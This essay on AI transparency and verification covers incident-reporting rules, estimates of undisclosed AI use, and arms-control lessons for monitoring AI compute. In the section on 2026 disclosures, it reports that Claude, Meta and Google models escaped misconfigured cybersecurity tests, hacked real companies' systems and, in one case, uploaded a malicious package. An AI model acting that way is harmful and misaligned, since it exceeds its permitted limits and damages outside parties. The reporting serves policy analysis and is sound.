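| SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services (for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police) |
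| AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The same kinds of harm | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | National authorities |

The last row has little practical effect yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, so they affect far more people than a laboratory accident usually would. For general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign in 2025, turns "without undue delay" into fixed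 reporting limits of two to 15 days, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The triggers for incident reports are narrow, especially in California. SB 53 does not require a developer to report the theft of a model if nobody is hurt, or a loss of control if the developer regains control before anyone is injured. Near misses are often the most useful incidents to study, because they are more frequent than disasters and have similar causes.

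The reports are also confidential. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and the AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets. Companies would probably report less without these protections, but outsiders gain much less than regulators because of them. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year. Forecasters may learn from it how many incidents companies reported, but it won't name the companies, so forecasts about a particular developer will be no easier to settle. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and those are confidential too.

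### One admission prompts others

The most revealing incident reports of 2026 may not have been compulsory. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

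Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Under SB 53, a break-in that injured nobody would not count as a loss of control, and the law's last trigger is unlikely to apply without deception.

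CNN reported a similar incident at Meta in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported one at Google in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

Anthropic's disclosure may have prompted the others, though the order of events doesn't prove it. Once one developer has described a faulty test, security staff elsewhere know what to search for in their own records, and journalists can ask every competitor a precise question. Admitting a mistake is also less damaging when a rival has already admitted the same one, because the first company to speak gets most of the attention. A company that denies everything and is later caught looks worse than those that admitted the mistake.

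Almost all the known cases became public within about six weeks in the summer of 2026. The cluster more likely reflects better detection than a sudden outbreak, because companies were checking for a mistake they had not previously known to look for, so counting incidents by when they became public can mislead. British government testers reported a further incident involving Claude that is not among Anthropic's four, so at least one case did not depend on the company's willingness to disclose it.

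### What providers see in their own logs

A company that runs a model on its own servers can log what customers type and what the model produces, which gives it direct evidence of use. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by locals who didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. The Iranian operators published or republished nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists.

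OpenAI could also compare the operators' efforts with their results. Some of the Russian claims spread far enough for officials to deny them, while the Iranians' AI-written social media comments attracted little attention. An outsider who found the articles could have guessed that a machine wrote them, but could not have linked them to particular accounts.

Logs are weaker evidence of what happens after the text leaves the provider. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). A provider may notice a group of accounts sending huge numbers of systematic questions, but it can't see whether someone then trained a model on the answers or how much the model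 improved. The size of any improvement is disputed. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The worst gap is in models that people run on their own machines. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models that anyone can download and run without leaving a log with the developer. The Chinese military laboratory that asked for 16 Nvidia chips wanted them to run these models. Providers also cannot always see what their own customers are doing. Anthropic cannot see the US military's prompts, and Microsoft could not see the files in Unit 8200's archive. Careful operators will therefore move to private models, and a growing share of the campaigns that providers catch will come from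 operators who took few precautions.

Providers also choose what to publish. OpenAI has more reason to announce that it stopped foreign propagandists than to describe a campaign it noticed a year too late. A list of bans can't show whether misuse is growing without the number of accounts investigated and the rules for choosing which cases to publish.

### Why honest reporters look worst

If readers treat longer disclosures as a sign of guilt, the firms and agencies that file them will learn to report less. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents a year and reports eight, while another has 40 and reports four. A newspaper that ranked them by reported incidents would call the first twice as dangerous, though it had a quarter as many incidents. Anthropic took this risk when it disclosed four break-ins. NASA became the second-largest AI user in the federal inventory mostly because it filled in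 the form more thoroughly.

Audits are the most direct remedy, because organisations that leave systems off the register risk being caught. GAO's work at the IRS suggests that auditors should check contracts first, since agencies forget or omit what their suppliers do for them. Auditors should also choose some organisations at random. If they find 50 systems in this sample and 35 are on the register, readers can estimate that the register contains about 70% of what it should. Readers can then compare organisations by how complete their reports are as well as by how many incidents they admit.

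Penalties encourage disclosure only if the expected fine is more than a firm expects to lose by disclosing. New York can fine an employer at most $1,500 a day for a single continuing violation, or $547,500 a year. If the chance of detection is one in 17, the expected fine is about $32,000. An employer with a bad audit might reasonably risk that rather than publish evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a developer with billions in revenue. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

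Aviation combines penalties with protection for people who report. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation staff in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within 10 days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally waive the penalty. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar scheme for AI developers could cover near misses that SB 53 leaves out, such as a test that reached the open internet. But pilots have a strong reason to report because radar or a colleague may expose the mistake anyway. A regulator with no access to a developer's logs has no comparable way to discover a near miss, so an amnesty without inspections would give the developer little reason to report one.

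## The case for estimating undisclosed use statistically

People who conceal their use of AI want to avoid being identified, but a statistician can estimate how common the practice is without identifying them or relying on confessions, leaks or forms. The estimate can also correct the counts from registers and incident reports. If 1,000 people use AI and 250 of them disclose it, the probability of disclosure is 25%. As long as that probability stays the same, a reader can multiply the next count of disclosures by four to estimate the total number of users.

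Researchers have made such estimates from the words in large collections of documents and from surveys that let respondents answer without exposing themselves.

### Counting words

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some ordinary words, such as "these" and "potential", became much more common in scientific papers. Finding one of them in a particular paper doesn't prove that AI helped with it, because people have always used these words, but a sudden rise across hundreds of thousands of papers needs an explanation.

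Suppose a collection mixes documents that people wrote alone with documents that AI helped to write. A word's frequency is the share of documents in which it appears at least once. Then:

Observed frequency = share × AI frequency + (1 − share) × human frequency

Here "share" is the proportion of documents written with AI's help. Solving for it gives:

Share = (observed frequency − human frequency) ÷ (AI frequency − human frequency)

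Suppose a word appears in 10% of documents written without AI, 60% of AI-assisted documents and 25% of the whole collection (invented figures). The share of documents in the collection that are AI-assisted is then (25 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10), or 30%.

Researchers can estimate how often words appear in human writing from documents published before ChatGPT, assuming that earlier trends would have continued. Their frequency in AI text is harder to estimate, because nobody knows which models the writers used or what they asked for. Some researchers generate their own AI text and count the words in it. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports that two groups did this for the same collection of computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got estimates of 35% and 18%.

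Holzwarth and colleagues avoid estimating how often AI-written abstracts use a given word by assuming that all of them do. This is the highest possible frequency, so the result is a minimum. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, while extrapolating the 2018 to 2022 trend gives 33%. The minimum share of AI-written abstracts is therefore (50 − 33) ÷ (100 − 33), or about 25%.

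Counting the documents that contain a single word gives a low minimum for the AI-assisted share, because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain that word. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore count documents that contain at least one word from a group. The method assumes that every AI-assisted document contains one of these words. This becomes nearly true as the group grows, so the minimum approaches the real share. If the group grows too large, almost every human document also contains one of its words, and the estimate becomes unstable. The researchers try groups of different sizes, discard the unstable ones and keep the highest minimum. In simulations with 100,000 documents a year and a known AI-assisted share, the estimate was always within two percentage points of the true share. The simulations test the calculation, but they can't show whether human writing would have stayed on its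 old trend.

### What the words reveal

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), an earlier study by Dmitry Kobak's group, used only the gap between observed and expected word frequencies. Studies that rely on this gap put the share of AI-assisted biomedical papers or abstracts in 2024 at 12% to 16%. The newer method estimates 31% for abstracts that year, rising to 68% in December 2025. Its estimate for full papers that month was 89%.

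The 2026 study covers almost 1.2 million open-access papers, and a full paper counts as AI-assisted if AI helped with any part of it. To compare sections fairly, Holzwarth and colleagues took random passages of 255 words. In December 2025, 68% of passages from discussion sections showed signs of AI, compared with 32% of those from methods sections. The difference between countries was even larger. The 2025 estimate was 85% for papers whose first author worked in South Korea and 28% for those whose first author worked in the United Kingdom, which fits the idea that many scientists use AI to improve their English.

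Companies and international organisations write with AI too. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses word frequencies to estimate AI use in 537,413 corporate press releases and 15,919 from United Nations (UN) country teams, published between January 2022 and September 2024. On Newswire, a distribution service for press releases, AI had written or substantially changed about 24% of the text by December 2023, and still about 24% in September 2024. The UN share rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024.

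Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates how much of a document AI wrote. Scores were near zero in 2021, but by 2026 four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI services, had the highest score, 13%. Pangram scored one article on the agency's website, praising a plan to make digital services easier for foreign visitors to use, as entirely AI-written. *Military Review*, a US Army journal, scored 10%.

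Finding no sign of AI use is less informative than finding one. Pangram found none in news releases from the White House science office, but the 2026 sample contained only five releases. Independent evidence that Pangram works well in Chinese is also limited, and Pangram's maker helped fund the study.

Legislators rarely disclose AI use. For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues had AI models summarise old British ministerial statements and Swedish parliamentary motions, then write new texts from the summaries. They trained a classifier to distinguish the originals from the AI versions and applied it to texts from 2021 onwards. The share it flagged rose steadily in both parliaments after 2022.

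| Collection | Date | Estimate | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers (Holzwarth and colleagues) | December 2025 | 89% | Papers with any sign of AI |
| Biomedical abstracts (Holzwarth and colleagues) | December 2025 | 68% | Abstracts with any sign of AI |
| Newswire press releases (Liang and colleagues) | September 2024 | 24% | Share of text |
| UN press releases (Liang and colleagues) | July to September 2024 | 14% | Share of text |
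| Chinese government sources (Atkinson and O'Bryan) | January to April 2026 | 7% | Share of text |
| US government sources (Atkinson and O'Bryan) | January to April 2026 | 5% | Share of text |

The table does not show that scientists use AI far more than companies do. If AI wrote one paragraph in ten of every paper, 100% of papers would contain AI text but only 10% of the text would come from AI.

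### Survey questions that protect the respondent

Many uses of AI leave no public text, so researchers also have to ask people about them. Respondents who fear punishment or embarrassment may lie, even in an anonymous survey. In a *list experiment*, they report only how many statements on a list are true of them.

Researchers divide respondents into two groups at random. One group gets a list of harmless statements, such as "I travelled by train last week". The other gets the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I used AI at work without permission". Respondents report how many statements are true of them, but not which ones. If the first group averages 1.40 true statements and the second 1.65, the extra 0.25 must come from the sensitive statement, so about 25% of people used AI without permission.

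*Hidden Topics* (2026) traces the idea to randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In a common version, each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% say "yes", about 50 percentage points come from heads. The other 10 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 20%.

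A list experiment works only if the groups are comparable, people count honestly and the sensitive statement doesn't change how they judge the others. Researchers also have to choose the harmless statements carefully, because someone for whom every statement is true has to report the maximum, which reveals that the sensitive one is true.

Protecting respondents' privacy also makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 0.9), the 25% estimate in the example would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of less than three points, though false answers could still bias the result.

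### When secrecy changes the answer

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates in May 2023. Students saw a list of harmless statements, such as getting a top mark or planning to take summer courses, and one group's list also included a statement that the student had cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT. The list experiment gave a cheating rate almost three times as high as the direct question did. These students had good reason to be careful, since their schools could expel repeat offenders and had sent out the survey invitations.

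A larger test found much less concealment. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,500 people who take part in paid studies on Prolific. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

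But both figures appear far too low when compared with chat logs. Sehgal and colleagues also obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They used an AI classifier to look for conversations that had contributed to a study answer, and found at least one for 68.4% of these people. About 63% of the survey sample used ChatGPT weekly. If those users behaved like the 408, and nobody else used AI in a study, about 43% of the sample would have done so at least once, three times the list estimate.

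Forgetfulness could explain much of the gap. The 408 people made an average of 1,747 submissions each while their chats were visible, and AI helped with only 1% of all submissions. Someone who asked ChatGPT for help once, two years ago, may not remember. A list experiment can remove the fear of admitting AI use, but it cannot correct for use that people have forgotten. The chat logs could also overcount users, because one misclassified conversation was enough to count someone as a user. The classifier agreed with a human reader on 88% of a sample of 100 submissions. But the logs could also miss some use, because most of the 408 also used other chatbots, whose logs Sehgal and colleagues did not have.

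The share of people who have ever used AI is also a poor guide to how much they use it. The busiest 5% of these users accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions.

### Asking about other people

Some researchers ask people about their peers' AI use because they expect respondents to be more honest about others than about themselves. For *Underreporting of AI use*, presented at a conference in April 2026, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI, but they estimated that 90% of their peers did. The two numbers should roughly match because the students and their peers belong to the same population, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*. In a second survey, students attributed the gap largely to shame and the fear of seeming incompetent.

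Students may instead overestimate their peers' use, as they often do with drinking and drugs. The Hechinger Report quotes one respondent who thought a small group of heavy users made AI look more common than it was.

The wording of the question may matter even more. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% said that "the average student" used AI. If 60% of students use AI, then the typical student does, and every respondent could say so without lying or misjudging anything. The gap would still appear. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of another American college, asked students to estimate the percentage of their peers who regularly used AI for schoolwork. The average estimate was 65.2%, while 61.6% reported using it themselves. So the Chicago result is weak evidence that 30% of students were hiding their AI use.

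### Measuring concealment directly

Estimates of use reveal concealment only if people had a duty to disclose. The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors submitting to its ten journals to say whether they used AI to prepare a manuscript. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale checked submissions from 2021 to 2024 with the AI-text detector Pangram, which flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024. Price (2025) reports in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* that fewer than 25% of authors who used AI disclosed it.

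The detector's results are strong evidence because it rarely raised false alarms. It flagged only 40 of the 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release, or 0.22%. At that rate, only about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts it flagged in 2024 would be mistakes.

The AACR banned its reviewers from using AI at all in late 2023, so their reviews are an even clearer case. The number of flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 that quarter. Evanko and Di Natale call this a drop of more than 50%, though it is 26% by their own figures. Detections then began to rise again, and in 2024 Pangram flagged 348 of 7,211 reviews, or 4.8%. At the earlier false alarm rate for reviews, only about two of those would have been flagged wrongly, and nearly all the rest probably broke the ban.

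Disclosure looks much rarer across science as a whole. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing. They estimate that in early 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it.

That ratio probably overstates concealment. He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgements, but some journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form. About 30% of the journals in their wider study had no AI policy in January 2025, so researchers publishing in them may not have had to disclose AI use. The ratio also divides a share of text by a share of papers. The AACR figures better show what happens when everyone has the same duty to disclose, although cancer researchers may not be typical.

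Some Prolific participants who hide their AI use run little risk of losing payment. Among submissions for which researchers had decided whether to pay, Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 that used AI even though the study's instructions banned it. The researchers paid for all 60. Even allowing for chance, the true rejection rate in such cases is probably below 5%. Some researchers may have noticed the AI and paid anyway.

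### What could bias the estimates

Word-frequency methods assume that human writing has not changed in unexpected ways. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that people have begun to copy AI's vocabulary in speech, which would make human writing look like AI writing. Other people avoid words such as "delve" because those words now raise suspicion of AI use. This has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

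Even a small change in human writers' vocabulary can affect the estimate. Suppose a group of words appears in 97.8% of papers, and the trend from before ChatGPT predicted 80%. The minimum share of papers written with AI help is then 17.8 ÷ 20, or 89%. If human writers had picked up enough AI vocabulary to raise their own frequency to 90%, the answer would be 78%. At 95%, it would be 56%. (These frequencies are invented to match the 2025 result.) Holzwarth and colleagues take some reassurance from a publisher's survey in mid-2025, in which over 70% of researchers said they used AI for help with writing. The survey makes a large error less likely, but the estimates will become less reliable every year as the writing from before ChatGPT gets older.

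New models also write differently from old ones. The levelling-off that Liang and colleagues found in 2024 could mean that most companies that wanted AI already had it, or that newer models had become harder to recognise. The estimated share of biomedical abstracts containing AI writing more than doubled between 2024 and December 2025. Scientists may use AI differently from press officers, but this increase is a reason to doubt that AI writing had stopped spreading.

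Careful editing removes some traces of AI use, and translation or paraphrasing can defeat a detector. Suvanto and colleagues argue that changing a few words is seldom enough to avoid detection, because their classifier combines many small features. None of these methods can reliably distinguish a sentence that AI corrected from one it invented. They also miss uses that never reach the final text, such as asking AI for ideas or having it analyse data.

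False alarms distort estimates most when AI use is rare. Liang and colleagues' method attributed 2% to 3% of press release text to AI even before ChatGPT existed. An error of that size hardly matters when the estimate is 24%, but it could easily hide a true share of 1%. A better detector has the same problem when use is even rarer. If AI had helped with 20 of 10,000 documents, a detector that caught all 20 and had the AACR's false alarm rate for abstracts would also flag 22 documents written without AI.

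If researchers know the false alarm rate, they can correct the total for it, but they still can't tell which flagged documents are false alarms. Atkinson and O'Bryan therefore recommend using a rise in scores to choose which offices to investigate through interviews and procurement searches, and not to accuse the writer of any one document.

### Why secret military use is hard to sample

A cheap outside measure would be especially useful for studying AI use at the Pentagon, which is exempt from the federal inventory. The score for *Military Review* suggests that some of its contributors, many of them serving officers, write with AI, but it doesn't show whether any of them have used AI to choose a target. Systems such as Lavender produce lists and alerts that stay on classified networks, so outsiders can't count the words in them.

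Secret programmes sometimes leave traces in public data. Atkinson and O'Bryan recall that in 1954 the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to work out that lithium was the fuel in the new hydrogen bomb. But he did not estimate how many bombs there were. To estimate the number of hidden AI programmes, researchers would need other evidence, such as overlapping lists of known cases or records of how smuggling was discovered.

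List experiments face a similar limit. An auditor with access to a company's 1,000 employees could use one to estimate how many have put confidential data into an unapproved chatbot. A government hiding a military programme would be unlikely to let an inspector question its officers, and the programme might be too small for the method to work. With a team of 40 and the same spread of answers as before, the margin of error would be about 56 percentage points, so an estimate of 50% would be compatible with anything from nobody on the team using the system to everyone using it.

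## The case that adequate monitoring will be refused

Inspectors who could walk through a data centre, read its logs and question its staff would learn far more than anyone can infer from cooling towers or word counts. Sceptics doubt that a government with important secrets will let inspectors in. They argue that even an honest government may have good reason to refuse.

### Why an innocent state may refuse

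Iraq repeatedly obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s, although it had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it had such weapons to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect his regime and his own life. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning about his security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

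If innocent governments refuse inspections as often as guilty ones do, people who estimate hidden AI can't treat a refusal as evidence of guilt.

Coe and Vaynman turn this trade-off between transparency and security into a model. One state promises not to arm, and another monitors it. If the first state cheats, the other finds out either because monitors notice or because the secret effort succeeds and the new weapon becomes obvious. Suppose the effort has a chance λ of succeeding in a given period, and monitors have a chance τ of noticing it. Ignoring the discount on future gains, cheating does not pay if:

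[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, and a cheat loses it if exposed. G is the gain from having the new weapon, and k is the cost of the effort. With invented values of 10 for S, 60 for G and 1 for k, monitors must detect at least 44% of attempts if the chance of success is 10%. If the chance of success rises to 15%, they must detect at least 76%.

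If the monitored state can safely allow only enough access for 60% detection, an agreement is possible in the slower case but not in the faster one. Coe and Vaynman show that without that security limit, some level of imperfect monitoring would always support a deal.

The model fits the arms talks between the world wars fairly well. The great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could count them. They never agreed to limit aircraft or armies, which would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few war supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to protect it. By the same logic, rival governments are more likely to agree to limit the size of data centres, which satellites can measure, than to limit what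 the computers inside may do.

The best counterexample is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. Its negotiators later asked for access to a single production plant, where they would use a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. They knew the Soviets could still hide some violations, but both governments decided that the remaining risks were tolerable. The treaty shows that better-designed inspections can sometimes rescue an agreement.

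### Missiles, microbes and chips

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies. Inspectors need to look more closely when military and civilian versions look alike. If armies and industries also use the technology widely, a closer look will reveal many unrelated secrets.

| | Military use easy to recognise | Military use hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
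| Few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various checks | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships: agreements that states monitor from outside | Biotechnology: agreement without verification; cyber weapons: no agreement |

Nuclear missiles were once hard to distinguish from space rockets. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles were in underground silos, while Soviet space rockets were larger and still launched from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

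Biotechnology became harder to bring under arms control as it spread through medicine and industry. A laboratory can work on the same microbe for peaceful or military reasons, and inspectors might take the laboratory's commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, and they expect AI to fall into it.

Their evidence for the dead zone is suggestive but thin. They rated 29 episodes in the history of 24 technologies, and only five fell into the zone. For one of the five, motor vehicles, they record no agreement and no serious attempt at one. They also left out components such as microprocessors, so their data cannot show whether states could agree to limit AI chips.

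Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, base their reply on those chips, which are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. They deliberately assume a hard case, in which developers can split training among small data centres, algorithms improve rapidly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even that work. They still conclude that rules on data centre computing, which are not verifiable today, could become so with five years of serious effort.

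Harack and colleagues largely agree with the sceptics about AI in mobile weapons. They rate the prospects for verifying detailed rules, including any requirement for human control, as "very limited" now and still "limited" after five years. Drones move and may have to work out of contact with any monitor, and few armies would let a rival examine their drones' software.

### Three inspections or seven

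Even with access, governments have to decide how much checking is enough. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that this decision is itself a political problem. Governments and their domestic critics use arguments about verification to get the outcome they already want. Opponents of an agreement can exploit real technical difficulties to block it.

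The dispute over a complete nuclear test ban is the standard example. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces its early demand for 20 inspections a year to the idea of sampling 20% of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 events a year. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven (TIME, *World Test Ban Chronology*), while the Soviets offered two or three.

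If inspectors had chosen among 100 events at random, their chances of visiting the site of a secret test would have been:

| Inspections a year | If there was one secret test | If there were ten (at least one visited) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Real inspectors would have done better than this by going to the most suspicious sites first. Seven inspections were clearly more useful than three, but neither government could determine from seismology whether a 53% chance of exposure was adequate.

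The negotiators did not treat the numbers as scientific thresholds either. Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes a quarrel over what the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said about a compromise in two informal conversations held without an interpreter. The Soviets thought he had suggested two to four inspections, but Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections altogether. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where a ban would have needed inspectors.

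Secrecy and politics both contributed to the failure. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The US Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that anyone could verify a ban, but they also wanted to keep testing to maintain American superiority. More inspections would not have answered that objection. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal before its enforcement is worth discussing.

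The American negotiator Paul Nitze later offered a more practical standard, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. He considered verification effective if it could detect any "militarily significant" violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. The test is sensible, but governments still have to agree on which violations are significant. With AI, they may disagree about whether a single secret training run would matter.

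### How each problem makes the others worse

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies all three arguments to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Daley places the computing needed for these runs between missiles and biotechnology. A large cluster of chips is easy to see, but the same cluster may serve scientists, paying customers and spies.

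A monitor who checked a computing cluster's chips, network traffic and workload could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Over several months, even brief reports that each run was legal might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments. AI makes such inferences easier, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them again years later with a better model.

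Governments would restrict what monitors receive to protect their secrets. That would leave more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement would use to demand stricter checks on the other country. Stricter checks would expose more secrets, so the other government would restrict access further. Better monitoring technology could make an agreement harder to reach, because each side would fear what the other might infer.

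This argument is plausible but untested, since nobody has negotiated such an agreement. Governments can also move in the opposite direction, as in the missile talks of the 1980s, when the Americans reduced their demands and made inspections safer for both sides. Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means separating the evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected state check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley considers this unproven against a hostile state.

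### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which might eventually verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | What it would reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of the programs, models and data that a chip used | Unsolved security problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
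| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Cheats might design code to fool the checks |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence |

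Monitors can combine readings from the power sensors with other measurements. An operator declares what its chips did, and monitors repeat a sample of that work on computers they trust. They then compare the total declared work with the total that the power readings imply. If the chips used much more electricity than the declared work needed, they may also have done undeclared work.

Harack and colleagues propose a way to run such checks without showing the monitors any secrets. As a data centre works, its hardware produces *cryptographic commitments*, short codes that commit the operator to a file's contents without revealing them. The operator later sends the files to a neutral data centre that both states have built and inspected. Computers there check that the files match the codes, so the operator cannot swap in different ones. They then run the monitor's tests and release only the results,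 so the monitor never sees the model.

If this worked perfectly, it would remove the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, but Harack and colleagues don't expect perfection. Nobody has yet built the neutral data centre, and they list designing it and securing the chips against very sophisticated attacks as research problems. They also say that inspectors cannot examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so an inspection could miss a hidden feature. Devices outside the chip might be ready after several months of focused work, but it is unclear how much they would cost or how long installing them everywhere would take.

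Baker and colleagues similarly concede that, until research advances substantially, a determined state could probably get around the layers that depend on chips, taps and sensors. Nobody knows how well the three layers that depend on people would work.

The benefit of six layers also depends on whether they fail independently. If they did, and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation (an invented figure), a cheat would escape all six less than 2% of the time. If the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three that depend on people, the cheat would escape 25% of the time. The two groups could also fail together, since loyal staff who tampered with the sensors would presumably lie in interviews too.

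### Evaluators inside laboratories

Companies face the same trade-off, but a government can force them to accept it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a US law that would place evaluators inside the leading AI laboratories. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

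An evaluator working inside a company, with access to its systems, could see models the company has not announced and find out how much research those models do, which satellite images and sales records cannot show. But the evaluator would also learn the training methods and release plans that competitors most want. Confidentiality agreements offer some protection because a company can sue an evaluator who breaks one, whereas a state has no such remedy against a foreign spy. Companies are therefore more likely to argue about which logs an evaluator may read than to keep evaluators out.

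According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised a different objection to Amodei's proposal. He called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Large developers can afford compliance staff more easily than small ones. That is a reason to exempt small developers, but it does not show that evaluators would learn nothing useful.

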